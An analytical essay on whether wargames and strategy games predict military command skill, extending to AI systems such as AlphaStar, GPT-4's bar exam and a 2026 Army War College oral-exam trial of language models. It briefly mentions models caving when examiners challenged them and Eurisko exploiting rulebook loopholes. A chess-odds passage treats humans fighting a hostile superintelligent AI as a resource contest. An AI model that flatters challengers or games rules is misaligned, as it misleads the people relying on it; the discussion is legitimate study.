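The last row is the same for every game. Rubel quotes Admiral Arleigh Burke, a destroyer commander in the Second World War: "Nobody can actually duplicate the strain that a commander is under".

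### A closer resemblance may not predict better

StarCraft resembles war more than chess does, but good StarCraft players wouldn't necessarily make better generals than good chess players. StarCraft players take hundreds of actions a minute, so some of the difference between them probably comes from their speed with a mouse and keyboard, which a general doesn't need.

Scores also depend on knowing a game's quirks. Marcel Plichta, an analyst writing for the Modern War Institute at West Point, gives the example of Victoria II, a game set in the nineteenth century. Players need liquor to create artillery units, so securing liquor becomes a strategic priority. Someone who has learned this will beat someone who has not, whatever their grasp of strategy. Plichta advises people learning strategy to play several games about the same kind of war, and to play against humans, because computer opponents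 tend to be predictable. The same advice would help in measuring skill, since the quirks of different games should partly cancel out.

Chess leaves out nearly everything involved in military command, but skill at chess could still predict skill at command if the patience and foresight that win games also help in war. The Army Air Forces' test of facts about aviation involved no flying, yet it predicted success in flight training.

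In 1995 a group of civilian money managers did strikingly well at a military wargame. Paul Van Riper, a general in the US Marine Corps, attributed this to their resilience and confidence in ambiguous situations. If he was right, the game may have measured qualities that a commander needs. But the result could equally mean that people can do well at such a game without being able to lead troops.

### Prussia and Newport

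In 1824 the Prussian army adopted a version of Kriegsspiel (German for "wargame") by an artillery lieutenant, Georg von Reisswitz. Players wrote orders to an umpire, who moved blocks representing troops across a detailed map and worked out losses with dice and tables. The game was meant to give officers practice in making decisions and writing clear orders. In the 1870s some umpires dropped most of the tables because they slowed play, and relied on their own judgement instead.

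Other armies took up the game after Prussia defeated Austria in 1866 and France in 1870–71. Those victories are poor evidence of the game's value, because Prussia also had better rifles than the Austrians, better artillery than the French and an excellent general staff.

The US Naval War College in Newport, Rhode Island, began two-sided games under William McCarty Little, who joined its faculty in 1887. Between the world wars, its students repeatedly gamed a war against Japan. Rubel writes that the games showed time after time how much a fleet on its way to the Philippines would need bases in the Mariana, Caroline and Marshall Islands. The navy still took many years to abandon the idea of sailing directly from Pearl Harbor to the Philippines.

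Admiral Chester Nimitz, who commanded the Pacific Fleet during World War II, later said that the Naval War College had played out the war with Japan so often that nothing in it was a surprise except the kamikaze attacks. *Why Wargaming Works* (Perla and McGrady, 2011) also cites these games as a prime example of success, because they helped train the commanders who won the war in the Pacific.

This testimony may be right about the games' value as training, but it can't show that the winners made better commanders. Nearly all the navy's senior admirals had attended the college, so there is no comparable group who had never played. Even if the games improved everyone who took part, the officers who won might have been no better in battle than those who lost. To find out, someone would have to compare officers' results in individual games with their records at sea. Nimitz's recollection also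 overstates how well the games prepared the navy, since Japan's long-range torpedoes surprised it badly in 1942.

The losing side also played wargames. CIMSEC's *Interwar-Period Gaming Today for Conflicts Tomorrow* describes how Hans von Seeckt, who led the German army after the First World War, made them essential to its officers' education.

The Japanese fleet's staff gamed its plan for the Battle of Midway in 1942. When a dice throw had American bombers sink a Japanese carrier, the umpires put the carrier back in play. Historians have often treated the umpires' decision as a sign of arrogance, since Japan went on to lose four carriers in the battle. Rubel defends it because the bombers were attacking in level flight, and bombers attacking that way had rarely hit ships. Rubel thinks the planners' real mistake was to ignore someone who asked what would happen if American carriers ambushed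 the fleet while it was attacking Midway, as they later did. That question was therefore the most useful thing to come out of the game, since the sinking that seemed to foretell the battle was only a lucky throw.

### What wargamers mean by validity

Rubel, a retired naval aviator who ran the college's wargaming department, considers knowledge from a game valid if it matches the real world well enough to help solve problems. War depends on too many accidents for a game to predict its outcome, so Rubel calls this knowledge "indicative". A game can show what might happen and suggest what might cause it, but someone still has to judge whether the lesson applies.

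In one game about a domestic disaster, a state agency learned that it had to request federal help formally rather than expect it to arrive. The lesson was correct and useful regardless of how well anyone had played. Rubel judges a game's validity by what people learn about a problem. A game that is valid in this sense can still be worthless to a psychologist selecting commanders, who needs to learn about the player from the result.

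Perla and McGrady argue that games work by giving players a "synthetic experience", in which they have to act, take responsibility and live with the consequences, and that this prepares them for real crises better than reading would. A fair test of this claim would compare players with non-players, and would not need to record who won.

Perla and McGrady also warn that a vivid game can teach something false. In June 2001 former senior officials played Dark Winter, a game about a smallpox attack on the United States. Its designers assumed that each patient would infect ten others, which Perla and McGrady consider far too many, and the epidemic became almost unstoppable. Sam Nunn, a former senator who had played the president, later told Congress that the players had been "desperate". Their distress came partly from a number the designers had chosen. Players' belief that they have learned something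 important is therefore weak evidence that they have.

### Why winning a wargame says little about the winner

Several of the faults Rubel finds in wargames, including luck, would make their results a poor measure of the players. In a game at the Naval War College, a small force beat a much larger fleet after hitting it five times in a row, with a one-in-five chance each time. The odds against this are about 3,000 to 1. A frustrated player on the losing side exclaimed, "This is a dice game, not a capabilities game!"

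Luck averages out over many games, but organisers usually run a professional wargame only once. If the better of two players wins 60% of the time, the weaker player wins a single game 40% of the time, and it would take about 65 games to have a 95% chance that the better player was ahead.

Umpires can influence the outcome of a game more than either player. In what Rubel calls freely assessed games, umpires decide the results of each move, and may choose them to create the situation that the sponsor wants to examine next. In one of Rubel's examples, umpires sink ships only to see how the staff will handle the reports. Rubel says that such games cannot show who would win. Rigidly assessed games, in which rules determine all the results, are better for this purpose, provided that the rules represent combat well.

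Players also take more risks than they would with real lives at stake. In Cold War games, those on the American side often lost groups of ships carrying landing forces because they had left the ships exposed. Nobody has to save forces for the next day, because the game ends after the last move. An army that promoted the winners would partly be selecting people who recognized that the losses weren't real and played accordingly.

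Wargamers have proposed safeguards. *Validity and Utility of Wargaming* (2017) recommends an independent review board and advises against letting a game's sponsor play the home side or judge the results. *Forging Wargamers* criticises leaders who expect an "electronic oracle" to pass or fail their plans. These safeguards would make a game's lessons more trustworthy, but its result still would not measure the player.

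### The missing comparison with real command

No published study appears to have compared officers' results in strategy games with how well they later commanded in war. The US Army did some related work around 1970. Helme, Willemin and Grafton (1971), in *Dimensions of Leadership in a Simulated Combat Situation*, concluded that simulated combat was useful for assessing leadership potential, particularly in junior officers. A second report, *Prediction of Officer Behavior in a Simulated Combat Situation*, used psychological tests to predict how officers would behave in the simulation. It announced further reports on the officers' performance in real assignments, some of them in combat. But the tests in that work were meant to predict behavior in the simulation, so even a successful follow-up would not by itself have shown that the simulation predicted performance in combat.

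A direct study would need a great many battles. Suppose game results correlate .3 with true skill at command. If researchers could measure each commander's skill perfectly, they would need about 85 commanders for an 80% chance of detecting the correlation. But the outcome of a battle also depends on numbers, equipment, terrain, the enemy and luck. If skill accounted for only a fifth of the variation in outcomes, the correlation between game results and battle outcomes would be .3 × √.2, or about .13, and the researchers would need about 430 commanders. Few armies have had that many officers who played the same game and commanded in comparable battles.

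Promotion also makes the comparison harder. Only officers who have passed many earlier rounds of selection command large forces, so range restriction would lower the correlation between game results and success in command. If the winners of staff-college games also got the best postings, they would lead better units and win more often, even without being better commanders.

The games have often left little to analyse. *Design of Battle Simulations for Command and Staff Training*, a 1988 US Army report, lists the lack of any way to measure performance among the faults of existing simulations. Perla and McGrady write that it is hard to record what happens in a role-playing game, and why, in enough detail to study it afterwards, and that nobody can repeat such a game exactly.

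Researchers have therefore used other simulations as the criterion. In one US Army evaluation, some officers played Full Spectrum Command, a video game about leading an infantry company. The researchers then had these officers and a comparison group command a company in a different simulation, and rated how well they adapted their decisions. Flaws in the procedure made the difference between the groups impossible to interpret. Even without those flaws, the evaluation could have shown only that one simulation prepares people for another.

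A more practical study would use field exercises, as the Navy used mock dogfights. An army could have every officer on a command course play several games with fixed rules and withhold the scores from promotion boards. Years later, it could compare the scores with how the officers' units did against the same practice enemy. Exercises lack real danger, but they include tired soldiers, broken vehicles and lost messages.

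### Civilization and business students

The closest published evidence comes from management. Simons, Wohlgenannt and colleagues (2020), in *Good gamers, good managers?*, had 40 business students play Civilization, a strategy game in which players build a society over thousands of years and compete with others. The students also did a series of exercises of the kind employers use to assess managers. Those with high scores in the game did better at problem-solving and at organising and planning.

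One would expect such a game to demand these skills, which makes the finding more believable. But with only 40 people, a correlation has to reach about .31 to pass the usual test of significance, and even then the true value could plausibly lie anywhere from about 0 to .57. The researchers also looked for correlations with several skills, which made it more likely that they would find one by chance.

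The study compared the students' results in the game with their results in a set of exercises, and nobody followed them into jobs. General mental ability could explain the result, since it probably helps with both the game and the exercises. An employer who already used an ability test would need to know whether adding Civilization improved its predictions. The evidence is weaker still for an army, because the students were not officers and nothing in the study resembled command under fire.

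### Officers who want more games

Officers who favour games usually defend them as training. The most senior recent advocate is Joseph Votel, a retired general who led US Central Command. In *Military Gaming to Stay Ahead, But Not the Kind You Think*, Votel (2025) argues that the armed forces should make digital games a core training tool because they let soldiers repeatedly practise making fast decisions and working with distant teammates, in situations too complex or costly to stage physically. He adds that China and Russia already train this way, and that games attract recruits.

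Votel's evidence that the games work is mostly the opinion of people who run them. Experienced soldiers in charge of the gaming centre at West Point, the US Army's academy, reported that cadets there communicated better and were quicker to decide and adapt. The staff had no comparison group, and cadets who choose to join may differ from the rest. The article discloses that Votel advises a games studio. Votel recommends that the Pentagon develop standard ways to measure whether gaming is effective.

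The Cove goes further and calls games like chess "a proven method" for developing the military mind. It cites studies linking chess to better academic results and notes that Napoleon and Robert E. Lee played on campaign. Napoleon's secretary, Bourrienne, considered him a poor player. One great general who was bad at chess doesn't refute the idea, but a list of generals who played supports it only if generals who lost battles played less.

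Rubel values wargames but doubts that most people who run them can tell good ones from bad. Rubel's objections apply more strongly to selecting officers than to training them. A teacher can discuss a lucky win or a reckless attack with the players afterwards, whereas a promotion board would see only the score. If promotion depended on a particular game, ambitious officers would study the quirks of that game that could help them win.

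### Beating a chess program that starts without its queen

Some people use strategy games to model the conflict itself instead of the commander's skill. People who worry about artificial intelligence sometimes compare humans fighting a superintelligent machine to a beginner facing a chess grandmaster. An amateur chess player on the forum LessWrong asked whether a much cleverer side must beat a stronger one, and pointed out that a beginner can beat a grandmaster who starts with too few pieces.

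The amateur had a rating of roughly 1,100, and the opponent was Stockfish 14, a chess program rated about 3,549. Chess ratings translate into an expected score:

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(rating difference ÷ 400)).

For a difference of 2,449 points, this is about one in 1.3 million. The amateur then removed some of Stockfish's pieces before each game. The table lists each side's material by the usual beginner's count, with a pawn worth 1 and a queen 9.

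| Removed from Stockfish | Material, amateur v Stockfish | Amateur's results |
|---|---|---|
| Queen | 39 v 30 | 9 wins in 10 games |
| Two bishops | 39 v 33 | About half won |
| Rook | 39 v 34 | 1 win in about 50 games |
| Knight | 39 v 36 | No wins in a few games |

The amateur tried to avoid blunders and to exchange pieces at every chance, since each equal exchange makes an existing lead matter more. Removing one of Stockfish's rooks helped the amateur far less than removing both its bishops, although a rook is worth only one point less than two bishops. Rooks start in the corners and do little until late in the game, and by then Stockfish had usually erased most of the amateur's lead.

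The amateur concluded that intelligence can't overcome a large enough disadvantage in resources, so a hostile AI might lose if people discovered it early. The amateur also admitted that the games provide very little evidence of how large that disadvantage would have to be in a real conflict.

Commenters objected that Stockfish was the wrong opponent. It picks the moves that work best against perfect replies, so when it is far behind it doesn't set traps for a weak opponent, as strong human players do. One grandmaster reached a rating of about 2,100 online while giving up the queen for a pawn early in every game.

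A later program, LeelaQueenOdds, confirmed the objection. Its developers trained it to play without a queen against a model of strong but fallible humans. One commenter put its strength without the queen at between 2,000 and 2,900 on the Lichess website's rating scale, depending on the time limit. The amateur was rated 1,200 and 1,600 on that scale. The extra queen with which the amateur had won nine games in ten would probably not have been enough against this opponent.

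Stockfish's rating of 3,549 accurately summarized how it plays with a full set of pieces, but did not measure how well it would play from a position its developers had never prepared it for. The amateur's rating was no better a guide, because it came from ordinary games, in which there is no large lead to protect by exchanging pieces.

Other commenters thought that even a perfect opponent would have shown little, because chess is so small and closed. Nobody can beat a careful player at noughts and crosses, however clever they are, and intelligence probably counts for more as a game offers more possible moves. In a real conflict, the weaker side can also hide, lie, find allies or wait until it is stronger, and a fast thinker doesn't have to wait for its turn. Defenders replied that the experiment was easy to run and could have had the opposite result. If Stockfish had kept winning without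 its queen, they said, that would have been a reason to worry more. The games show that superior skill doesn't guarantee victory under at least one set of rules, but they can't be used to estimate the odds under any other.

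## Human games and exams given to machines

A person with Stockfish's chess rating of 3,549 would be the strongest player in history by a wide margin. Most people would assume that such a person was also highly intelligent, but few would assume the same of Stockfish. How well a chess rating predicts other abilities depends on how strongly those abilities correlate with chess skill in the kind of player being rated. Psychologists have measured such correlations in people, but a machine may reach the same rating in a way that no person could.

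### Chess players and chess programs

Even among people, skill at chess is a weak guide to intelligence. *The relationship between cognitive ability and chess skill* (Burgoyne, Sala and colleagues, 2016) pooled 19 studies with 1,779 participants. Chess skill correlated at .24 on average with four broad abilities: reasoning, knowledge, short-term memory and processing speed. A player two standard deviations better than the average player should therefore be about half a standard deviation above that player in these abilities, or roughly 7 IQ points.

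The correlation between chess skill and reasoning was .32 among players without an official rating, but .14 among rated players. The rated players were unusually alike in skill, but correcting for this range restriction raises their correlation only to about .19. Nearly all the unrated players were children who took a chess test instead of playing in tournaments, so we can't tell from these studies whether age, skill or the kind of test explains the difference. Whether someone plays chess seriously may be a better indicator of intelligence than how well they play. In the five studies that reported IQ, the players averaged about 120, against 100 in the general population.

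A person learns chess with the same brain they use for everything else. Someone with a good memory and good reasoning will probably learn chess faster and also do better at other things that need memory and reasoning. A programmer, on the other hand, can make a machine better at chess without making it better at anything else:

reasoning ability → chess strength ← search speed

People differ much less from each other than from computers in how many positions they can examine per second, so a high rating is some evidence that a person reasons well. A fast enough computer can reach the same rating without good reasoning.

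The mathematician Claude Shannon, one of the founders of AI research, argued in *Programming a computer for playing chess* (Shannon, 1950) that chess was the ideal game to start with because its rules and goal are sharply defined, the problem is neither trivial nor hopeless, and people generally think that skilful play requires thinking. He wrote that a solution would force us either to admit that machines can think or to narrow our concept of thinking. Shannon also foresaw in the paper, according to AI Impacts' *Early Views of AI*, machines that would make strategic decisions in simplified military operations.

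Herbert Simon, another pioneer, went further in 1958, writing that whoever devised a successful chess machine would seem to have "penetrated to the core of human intellectual endeavor" (quoted in Ensmenger, 2011, *Is Chess the Drosophila of AI?*). Researchers later called chess the drosophila of AI, after the fruit fly that geneticists study to learn about more complicated animals. The Computer History Museum attributes this interest in chess to a Western tradition that ranks logic and mathematics above physical, emotional and social skills.

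In May 1997, IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in a six-game match. Deep Blue worked mainly by search, listing its possible moves, the opponent's replies, its own answers to those, and so on for many moves ahead. A formula scored the position at the end of each line by factors such as the pieces left and the safety of the king. Deep Blue then worked backwards from these scores to find its best move, assuming that each side would always choose its best option. Its special chips could examine about 200 million positions a second.

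Deep Blue could only play chess. Simon's prediction was wrong, because engineers had built a champion without explaining how people think. Most people took the second of Shannon's options and stopped regarding good chess as proof of thought. An investigator who finds a new cause of high scores ought to change what they infer from them, although critics sometimes call this moving the goalposts. Ratings remained an excellent measure of progress in computer chess, but they were much less useful for the purpose Dr. Dobb's once suggested, measuring how far AI still was from its goals.

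### Eurisko's fleets

In 1981, sixteen years before Deep Blue's victory, the computer scientist Douglas Lenat won a national war game tournament with a fleet designed by a program called Eurisko. Players spent an imaginary trillion credits on a space fleet, following a long rulebook, and then fought one another. Eurisko simulated battles, changed the designs and revised its own rules of thumb, while Lenat reviewed the results and discarded bad ideas. Its fleet had 96 ships, most of them slow and heavily armoured with many small weapons, while most opponents brought about 20 powerful ships.

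The organisers changed the rules for 1982, and Eurisko won again. One of its tricks was to destroy its own damaged ships, because they slowed the fleet. The organisers then made it clear that another win would end the tournament, and Lenat stopped entering.

Eurisko's main advantage was that it could try far more fleets than a person could and find loopholes in the rulebook. If a person had won twice, other players might have credited them with a gift for strategy. Eurisko's discoveries would help a real navy only where the rulebook was accurate. The second win is better evidence of a general skill than the first, since Eurisko could not simply reuse its old fleet. But Lenat gave Eurisko only 40% of the credit, so the wins measured what he and the program could do together.

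### Whether AlphaStar won by strategy or speed

StarCraft seemed a better test than chess because players have to manage an economy and fight enemies they can't always see. In December 2018 AlphaStar, a program from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, beat two professional players, each by five games to none. It had learned by imitating recorded human games and then playing against versions of itself.

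Many players complained that it had won by controlling its units faster and more precisely than a person could. DeepMind replied that it had limited the program's speed, and the overall figures seemed to support this. Korzekwa (2019), in *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*, examined what the two sides were doing when they were fastest:

| Actions per minute | Human professionals | AlphaStar |
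|---|---|---|
| Average in its second game against the player MaNa | 270 | 180 |
| Fastest five seconds of that game | 615 | 495 |
| Fast five-second bursts during combat, all games studied | Mostly 200 to 350 | Over 400 in 14 cases |

MaNa's fastest burst came early in the game, when he mostly switched back and forth between groups of units without giving them new orders. AlphaStar was fastest in battle, when every action mattered and none was a misclick. In each of its wins over MaNa, it peaked at nearly 500 actions a minute or more in combat. Korzekwa found no clear case of a professional reaching that speed in combat, and one professional won a match without exceeding 215. AlphaStar could also see the whole map at once, except for areas hidden from both players, while a person has to move a camera.

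Korzekwa concluded that speed had probably decided the matches, but nobody could be sure. In a sixth game, AlphaStar had to use a camera, and MaNa won by exploiting an obvious weakness in how it handled its units. The camera may not be why AlphaStar lost, because this version had also had only half as much training.

DeepMind then tried to remove the unfair advantages. In *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues describe a version that had to use a camera view and could take at most 22 different actions in any five seconds, or 264 a minute. It played anonymously against people online in 2019 and finished above 99.8% of ranked players. A version that had only imitated human games finished above 84%.

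These results are much better evidence of strategic skill, though they don't isolate it completely, because a computer can still place each of its 22 actions with perfect accuracy. In a simplified experiment, Vinyals and colleagues found that a lower limit on actions made AlphaStar weaker, as expected if speed matters. But a higher limit also made it weaker, perhaps because it then refined small manoeuvres during training instead of learning varied strategies.

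In online games that players attributed to AlphaStar, Korzekwa noticed blunders that skilled people almost never make. It trapped its own units behind its buildings, or stuck to a plan that was plainly failing. A person at that level has nearly always learned to avoid such blunders on the way up, so opponents can assume basic good sense. AlphaStar's rating measured how often it won, but didn't guarantee the skills that usually come with such a rating. The rating came from single games against many opponents, and Vinyals and colleagues point out that it doesn't measure how easily one opponent could learn to exploit AlphaStar over repeated games.

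### GPT-4 takes the bar exam

When OpenAI released its language model GPT-4 in March 2023, it said the model had passed a simulated bar exam, the American test for new lawyers, with a score around the top 10% of test-takers. Newspapers and legal scholars widely repeated the figure.

Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, could find no documented source for it. The likeliest one was a chart of results from the exam that Illinois held in February 2019. Most people who sit the exam in February have already failed it in July, so they make an easy comparison group. The median February score was about 264 out of 400, against 282 in July. Martínez kept GPT-4's reported score of 298 and estimated where it would rank in other groups:

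| Comparison group | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Essays |
|---|---|---|---|
| July test-takers | 68th percentile | 86th | 48th |
| First-time test-takers | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| First-time test-takers who passed | 45th to 48th | 69th | 15th |

The researchers who first gave GPT-4 the exam rejected the lower estimate, according to VnExpress' *Stellar or so-so?*. Martínez reproduced the multiple-choice score but doubted the essay score because of how the researchers marked the essays.

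The dispute over percentiles matters less than what a pass means. A new lawyer who passes has usually also spent three years at law school and can be expected to remember a client's instructions from one week to the next. Examiners don't test that kind of memory because they can assume it. Martínez adds that the exam covers general law rather than the law of any one state, and that a lawyer's work doesn't consist of answering multiple-choice questions. People also take the exam without books, whereas GPT-4 was trained on so much text that it was in effect taking an open-book exam.

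Suppose scores on the multiple-choice and essay halves of the exam correlate .6 among people who pass. Only about one in 25 of them would then do better on multiple choice than on essays by as much as GPT-4 did. Such an unusual profile gives an examiner reason to suspect that the total doesn't mean what it means for most candidates. Much stronger models have since replaced GPT-4, so its marks don't show what AI can do in law today, but the same questions apply to the newer models' marks.

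### The oral exam for senior officers

Officers at the US Army War College, which prepares them for the most senior posts, must pass an oral exam after their core courses. A panel asks three questions from a list of 12 that students see in advance, and follows each answer with about ten minutes of questions they have not seen. The panel marks how well students integrate what they have learned, think strategically and communicate. A student needs at least a B in each of these skills.

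In February and March 2026, the college gave this exam by voice to four commercial AI models in a trial called MilBench. The models had received no course materials. Boyce, Nagl and Wheaton (2026) report in *Can AI Pass the US Army War College?* that the eight examiners, working in three panels, failed none of the models. Claude Opus 4.6 averaged an A, and ChatGPT 5.2, Gemini 3.1 and Grok 4.2 each averaged a B-plus. Six of the eight examiners rated the models' overall performance as average or better compared with graduating students.

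The marking was somewhat lenient. ChatGPT got a B-minus in at least one category, which would fail a student, but it passed because Boyce and colleagues counted combined grades. Some sessions lasted only 15 minutes, while a student's exam usually takes an hour. All the examiners knew they were marking machines, and one gave marks in the A range but later predicted grades from below average to failing. Claude's lead was statistically significant, but the calculation treated 58 marks as independent even though each examiner gave several marks to the same performance. Claude still led in all three panels.

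The follow-up questions revealed faults that a written test might have missed. ChatGPT referred to a course curriculum it had never seen. Gemini gave worse answers after 10 to 15 minutes, and examiners compared it to a tired student. All four models tended to give in when an examiner challenged them.

Boyce and colleagues conclude that the models have an adequate grasp of strategic theory, but that the exam doesn't test whether they could make independent decisions when the stakes are high. They consider the models unready for roles where leaders would depend on them in such situations. They also argue that an oral exam tests AI better than a fixed list of questions does, and that the college should put more weight on judgement now that machines can supply the knowledge.

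The examiners are right to be cautious about command of the subject, but they go too far in suggesting that a student who stands firm shows a kind of engagement that AI cannot. They concede that students also give in under pressure. They could have compared students and models by challenging correct and incorrect answers equally often and counting how often each group abandoned a correct one.

Wilcox and Metcalf (2026), in *AI Command and Staff*, argue that language models can help with the science of control but are by design incapable of the art of command, because they only extend patterns from their training data. These terms come from US Army doctrine, where the science of control covers procedures and information, and the art of command covers judgement, experience and the ability to inspire people.

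Wilcox and Metcalf's evidence, which they call anecdotal, comes from two exercises in 2025 with a system based on GPT-4o, an older model. In one, a team kept to a plan that ignored limits on resources, and a member defended it by saying, "The machine said it was okay." In the other, students planned a response to a Chinese cyberattack without considering Taiwan, and the system didn't suggest that they consider it. Since the students and the system both missed Taiwan, the exercise doesn't show that people have an ability the machine lacks.

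### What it would take to infer command ability

The officers who take the War College exam have typically served for about two decades, and the army has promoted them repeatedly for how they led people. The exam only has to show that they have added some theory to this experience. A machine that passes has shown that it knows the theory, but it lacks the experience. The exam can't show what difference that makes because it wasn't designed to measure it.

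The college could start by mixing transcripts from students and models and having examiners mark them without knowing which was which, as Boyce and colleagues propose. This would show whether the models' answers are as good as the students'. To find out whether the marks predict skill in command, someone would also have to compare them with results in a more realistic task. For example, models and officers could each run a headquarters through the same series of unfamiliar exercises, with false reports, orders that subordinates misunderstand and an opponent who tries to deceive them. Umpires who didn't know whether a model or an officer was in charge could then judge the decisions.

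Even if officers with better marks did better in the exercises, the same might not be true of machines. To find out, testers would need to compare the marks and exercise results of many different AI systems. With four systems, a correlation would have to exceed .95 to be statistically significant, and with 20 it would have to exceed .44. Systems that share training data or methods would provide less evidence than the same number of independent systems.

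Good results in such exercises would support using a model to plan operations or advise a commander, but they would not show whether soldiers would follow it in danger. Scores also can't settle whether a machine can be accountable for its orders, because that is a question of law and ethics.

### Success at many games

One could object that each of these examples concerns a single game or exam. A developer can build a machine just for chess, but can't tailor one to fifty games they have never seen. A machine that did well at all fifty would probably have some general ability, even if every game was designed for people.

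Suppose that, across AI systems, the result in any one game correlates only .3 with general strategic ability, and that everything else affecting the result is specific to that game. The average result over ten games would then correlate .71 with strategic ability, and the average over fifty games .91. These figures assume that the other influences are independent from game to game. If familiarity with a format that all the games share also correlates .3 with each result, averaging more games cannot raise the correlation with strategic ability above .71.

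Kim, Ahn and colleagues (2026), in *RTSGameBench*, provide some relevant evidence. They tested eight AI models, though not the strongest available by late 2026, on Beyond All Reason, a strategy game with larger maps and armies than StarCraft. The game paused while a model decided what to do, so speed gave it no advantage. People played through the same interface. The table compares their win rates against the game's built-in opponents with those of the best model, Gemini 3.7 Flash:

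| Match | People, easiest level | Gemini, easiest level | People, hardest level | Gemini, hardest level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One against one | 100% | 100% | 100% | 30% |
| Two against two | 100% | 83% | 100% | 20% |
| Three against four | 100% | 17% | 80% | 0% |
| Four players, each alone | 100% | 20% | 70% | 0% |

At the easiest level, Gemini and the people both won every duel, but the people also won every four-player game, while Gemini won only a fifth. The same duel score therefore went with very different results in the harder match, which is a failure of predictive invariance. Part of the reason is that easy duels can't distinguish good players from excellent ones, since the people won all the hard duels too.

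The scores also depended on the software that turned a model's decisions into orders for its units. At the middle level, Gemini won 43% of duels with Kim and colleagues' own software, 23% with another system, and none with two others. When they removed the part of their software that let Gemini command units in groups, its win rate fell to 7%. A low score may therefore reflect poor control software rather than poor strategy.

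Kim and colleagues also gave the models five smaller games, each emphasising one demand, such as managing resources or cooperating with an ally. The models had different strengths. At the middle level, Grok 4.6 beat Gemini at meeting production targets (83% to 67%) but did far worse at defending several places at once (13% to 60%).

Taken together, though, the small games predicted success in full matches very well. With each model's win rates averaged over the difficulty levels, single small games correlate between about .6 and .9 with success in full matches. The average of all five correlates at about .96, or about .94 without Gemini, the clear leader. Eight models are a small sample, but one would expect this pattern if a broad set of games measures an ability that no single game measures well.

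All these games ran on the same engine, with the same software controlling the units, so the top models may have done best only because they suited that set-up. Kim and colleagues have built a system that turns a written request into a new small game. This would let testers use games that model developers had not prepared for, but those games would run on the same engine and could share its quirks. A stricter test would check whether the models' ranking in these games predicts their ranking in a different kind of task, such as planning a relief operation from conflicting reports.

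## Whether AI benchmarks measure capabilities or only predict them

AI researchers usually name a benchmark after an ability, such as reasoning, and readers tend to take a high score as proof of that ability. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, looked into how often the people who build benchmarks give grounds for this. They searched the papers of six leading AI conferences up to 2024 and found 445 that introduced a benchmark for language models. A team of 29 experts then answered a list of questions about each paper:

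| What the paper did | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| Defined the ability it set out to measure | 78.2% |
| Gave any evidence of construct validity | 53.4% |
| Compared the benchmark with others for similar abilities | 35.2% |
| Compared it with a more realistic setting | 31.2% |
| Used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results | 16.0% |
| Used complete real-world tasks | Under 10% |

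The standard for evidence was low. A paper could meet it by merely suggesting that its design captured users' intentions better than earlier designs. The percentages are also approximate, because when two experts reviewed the same paper, they agreed only moderately.

Some of the missing checks are simple. Bean and colleagues give the example of a benchmark that reuses questions from a calculator-free maths competition. The setters chose numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so the scores are a poor guide to how well a model calculates with awkward numbers.

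### Tests with the same name

In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) adapted Campbell and Fiske's multitrait–multimethod matrix to test whether benchmarks measure what they are named for. They ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks. Developers designed 17 of these to measure capabilities, such as reasoning and knowledge, and 39 to measure aspects of safety, such as bias or refusing dangerous requests.

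The researchers gave the same label to benchmarks whose developers described them in similar terms. They dropped four benchmarks on which the models scored too much alike, and four on which problems with the answer format seemed to have distorted the rankings. For every pair of the remaining 48, they ranked the models on both benchmarks and calculated the correlation between the two rankings. If the labels are accurate, benchmarks should agree closely when they share a label and less when they don't.

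Capability tests with the same label agreed with each other, but a reasoning test and a knowledge test generally agreed about as well as two reasoning tests did. Only summarisation was distinct from the other capabilities. Safety tests often disagreed even when they had the same label. For bias, refusal and the detection of unsafe content, many of the correlations were close to zero or negative.

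Desai and colleagues then looked at individual answers, using the simplest model from item response theory, a branch of psychometrics:

chance of a right answer = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty)).

For each pair of benchmarks, the researchers hid a fifth of the answers and predicted them twice, once using a single ability per AI model for both benchmarks and once using a separate ability for each benchmark. They scored the predictions by how often a right answer had a higher predicted chance of being right than a wrong answer. Using separate abilities raised this score by an average of .016 for pairs of reasoning tests and .011 for pairs of one reasoning test and one knowledge test. Separating reasoning from knowledge therefore helped no more than separating reasoning tests from one another.

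Treating abilities as separate helped most, by .062, when one benchmark tested whether models refuse harmful requests and the other tested whether they wrongly refuse harmless ones. Models that did well on one tended to do badly on the other. Desai and colleagues treat this as a case where two labels are distinct, but a single tendency to refuse could produce the same pattern, because a model that refuses everything gets full marks on the first benchmark and none on the second.

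### Shared methods and a test of bias

How a benchmark was marked affected the rankings at least as much as its label did. Desai and colleagues used a regression to predict how closely two benchmarks would agree from whether they shared a label and whether they shared a format. The coefficient was .275 for format and .138 for label. When the researchers reduced format to two categories, tests marked by a language model and all other tests, its coefficient rose to .526, and sharing a label no longer predicted closer agreement.

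Tests of social bias had the same problem. A benchmark's scores for gender bias agreed more closely with its own scores for racial bias than with another benchmark's scores for gender bias. Campbell and Fiske had found this fault in interviews about fathers and bosses.

BBQ, a widely used bias test, seems to measure reasoning. In a typical question, the model reads that Maria and John often go to the gym together and must answer who is strong. The right answer is that the passage doesn't give enough information to tell. A model might answer "John" because it is prejudiced or because it reasons badly. Models' rankings on BBQ accuracy correlated more strongly with reasoning tests than with other bias tests, by .15 on average (95% interval .07 to .23). BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result that companies publish when they release a model.

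Weak agreement between safety tests doesn't prove the tests are bad. "Bias" may cover several largely unrelated traits, in which case good tests of each would correlate weakly. Random error also lowers correlations. But neither explains BBQ's closer relation to reasoning. The main findings also held separately for models released before and after October 2024, so they don't depend on one generation of models.

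### Why capability scores rise together

People's scores on nearly all mental tests correlate positively, and psychologists summarise the overlap as a general factor. AI models show a similar pattern. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) cites a study of 591 models on 12 tests in which the average correlation between tests was .73. The general factor correlated about .6 with the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. Other studies have extracted three factors from 27 tasks and eight from 44 benchmarks. The counts differ partly because researchers use different rules to decide how many factors to keep.

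A general factor doesn't have to be a general ability. It would also appear if larger models reasoned better and knew more for separate reasons:

reasoning ← size → knowledge

If we tested children aged 5 to 15 together, their height would correlate strongly with their vocabulary, because older children are taller and know more words. A tape measure and a vocabulary test would still measure different things. Likewise, a strong correlation between scores on reasoning tests and knowledge tests can't show that either kind of test measures the wrong thing.

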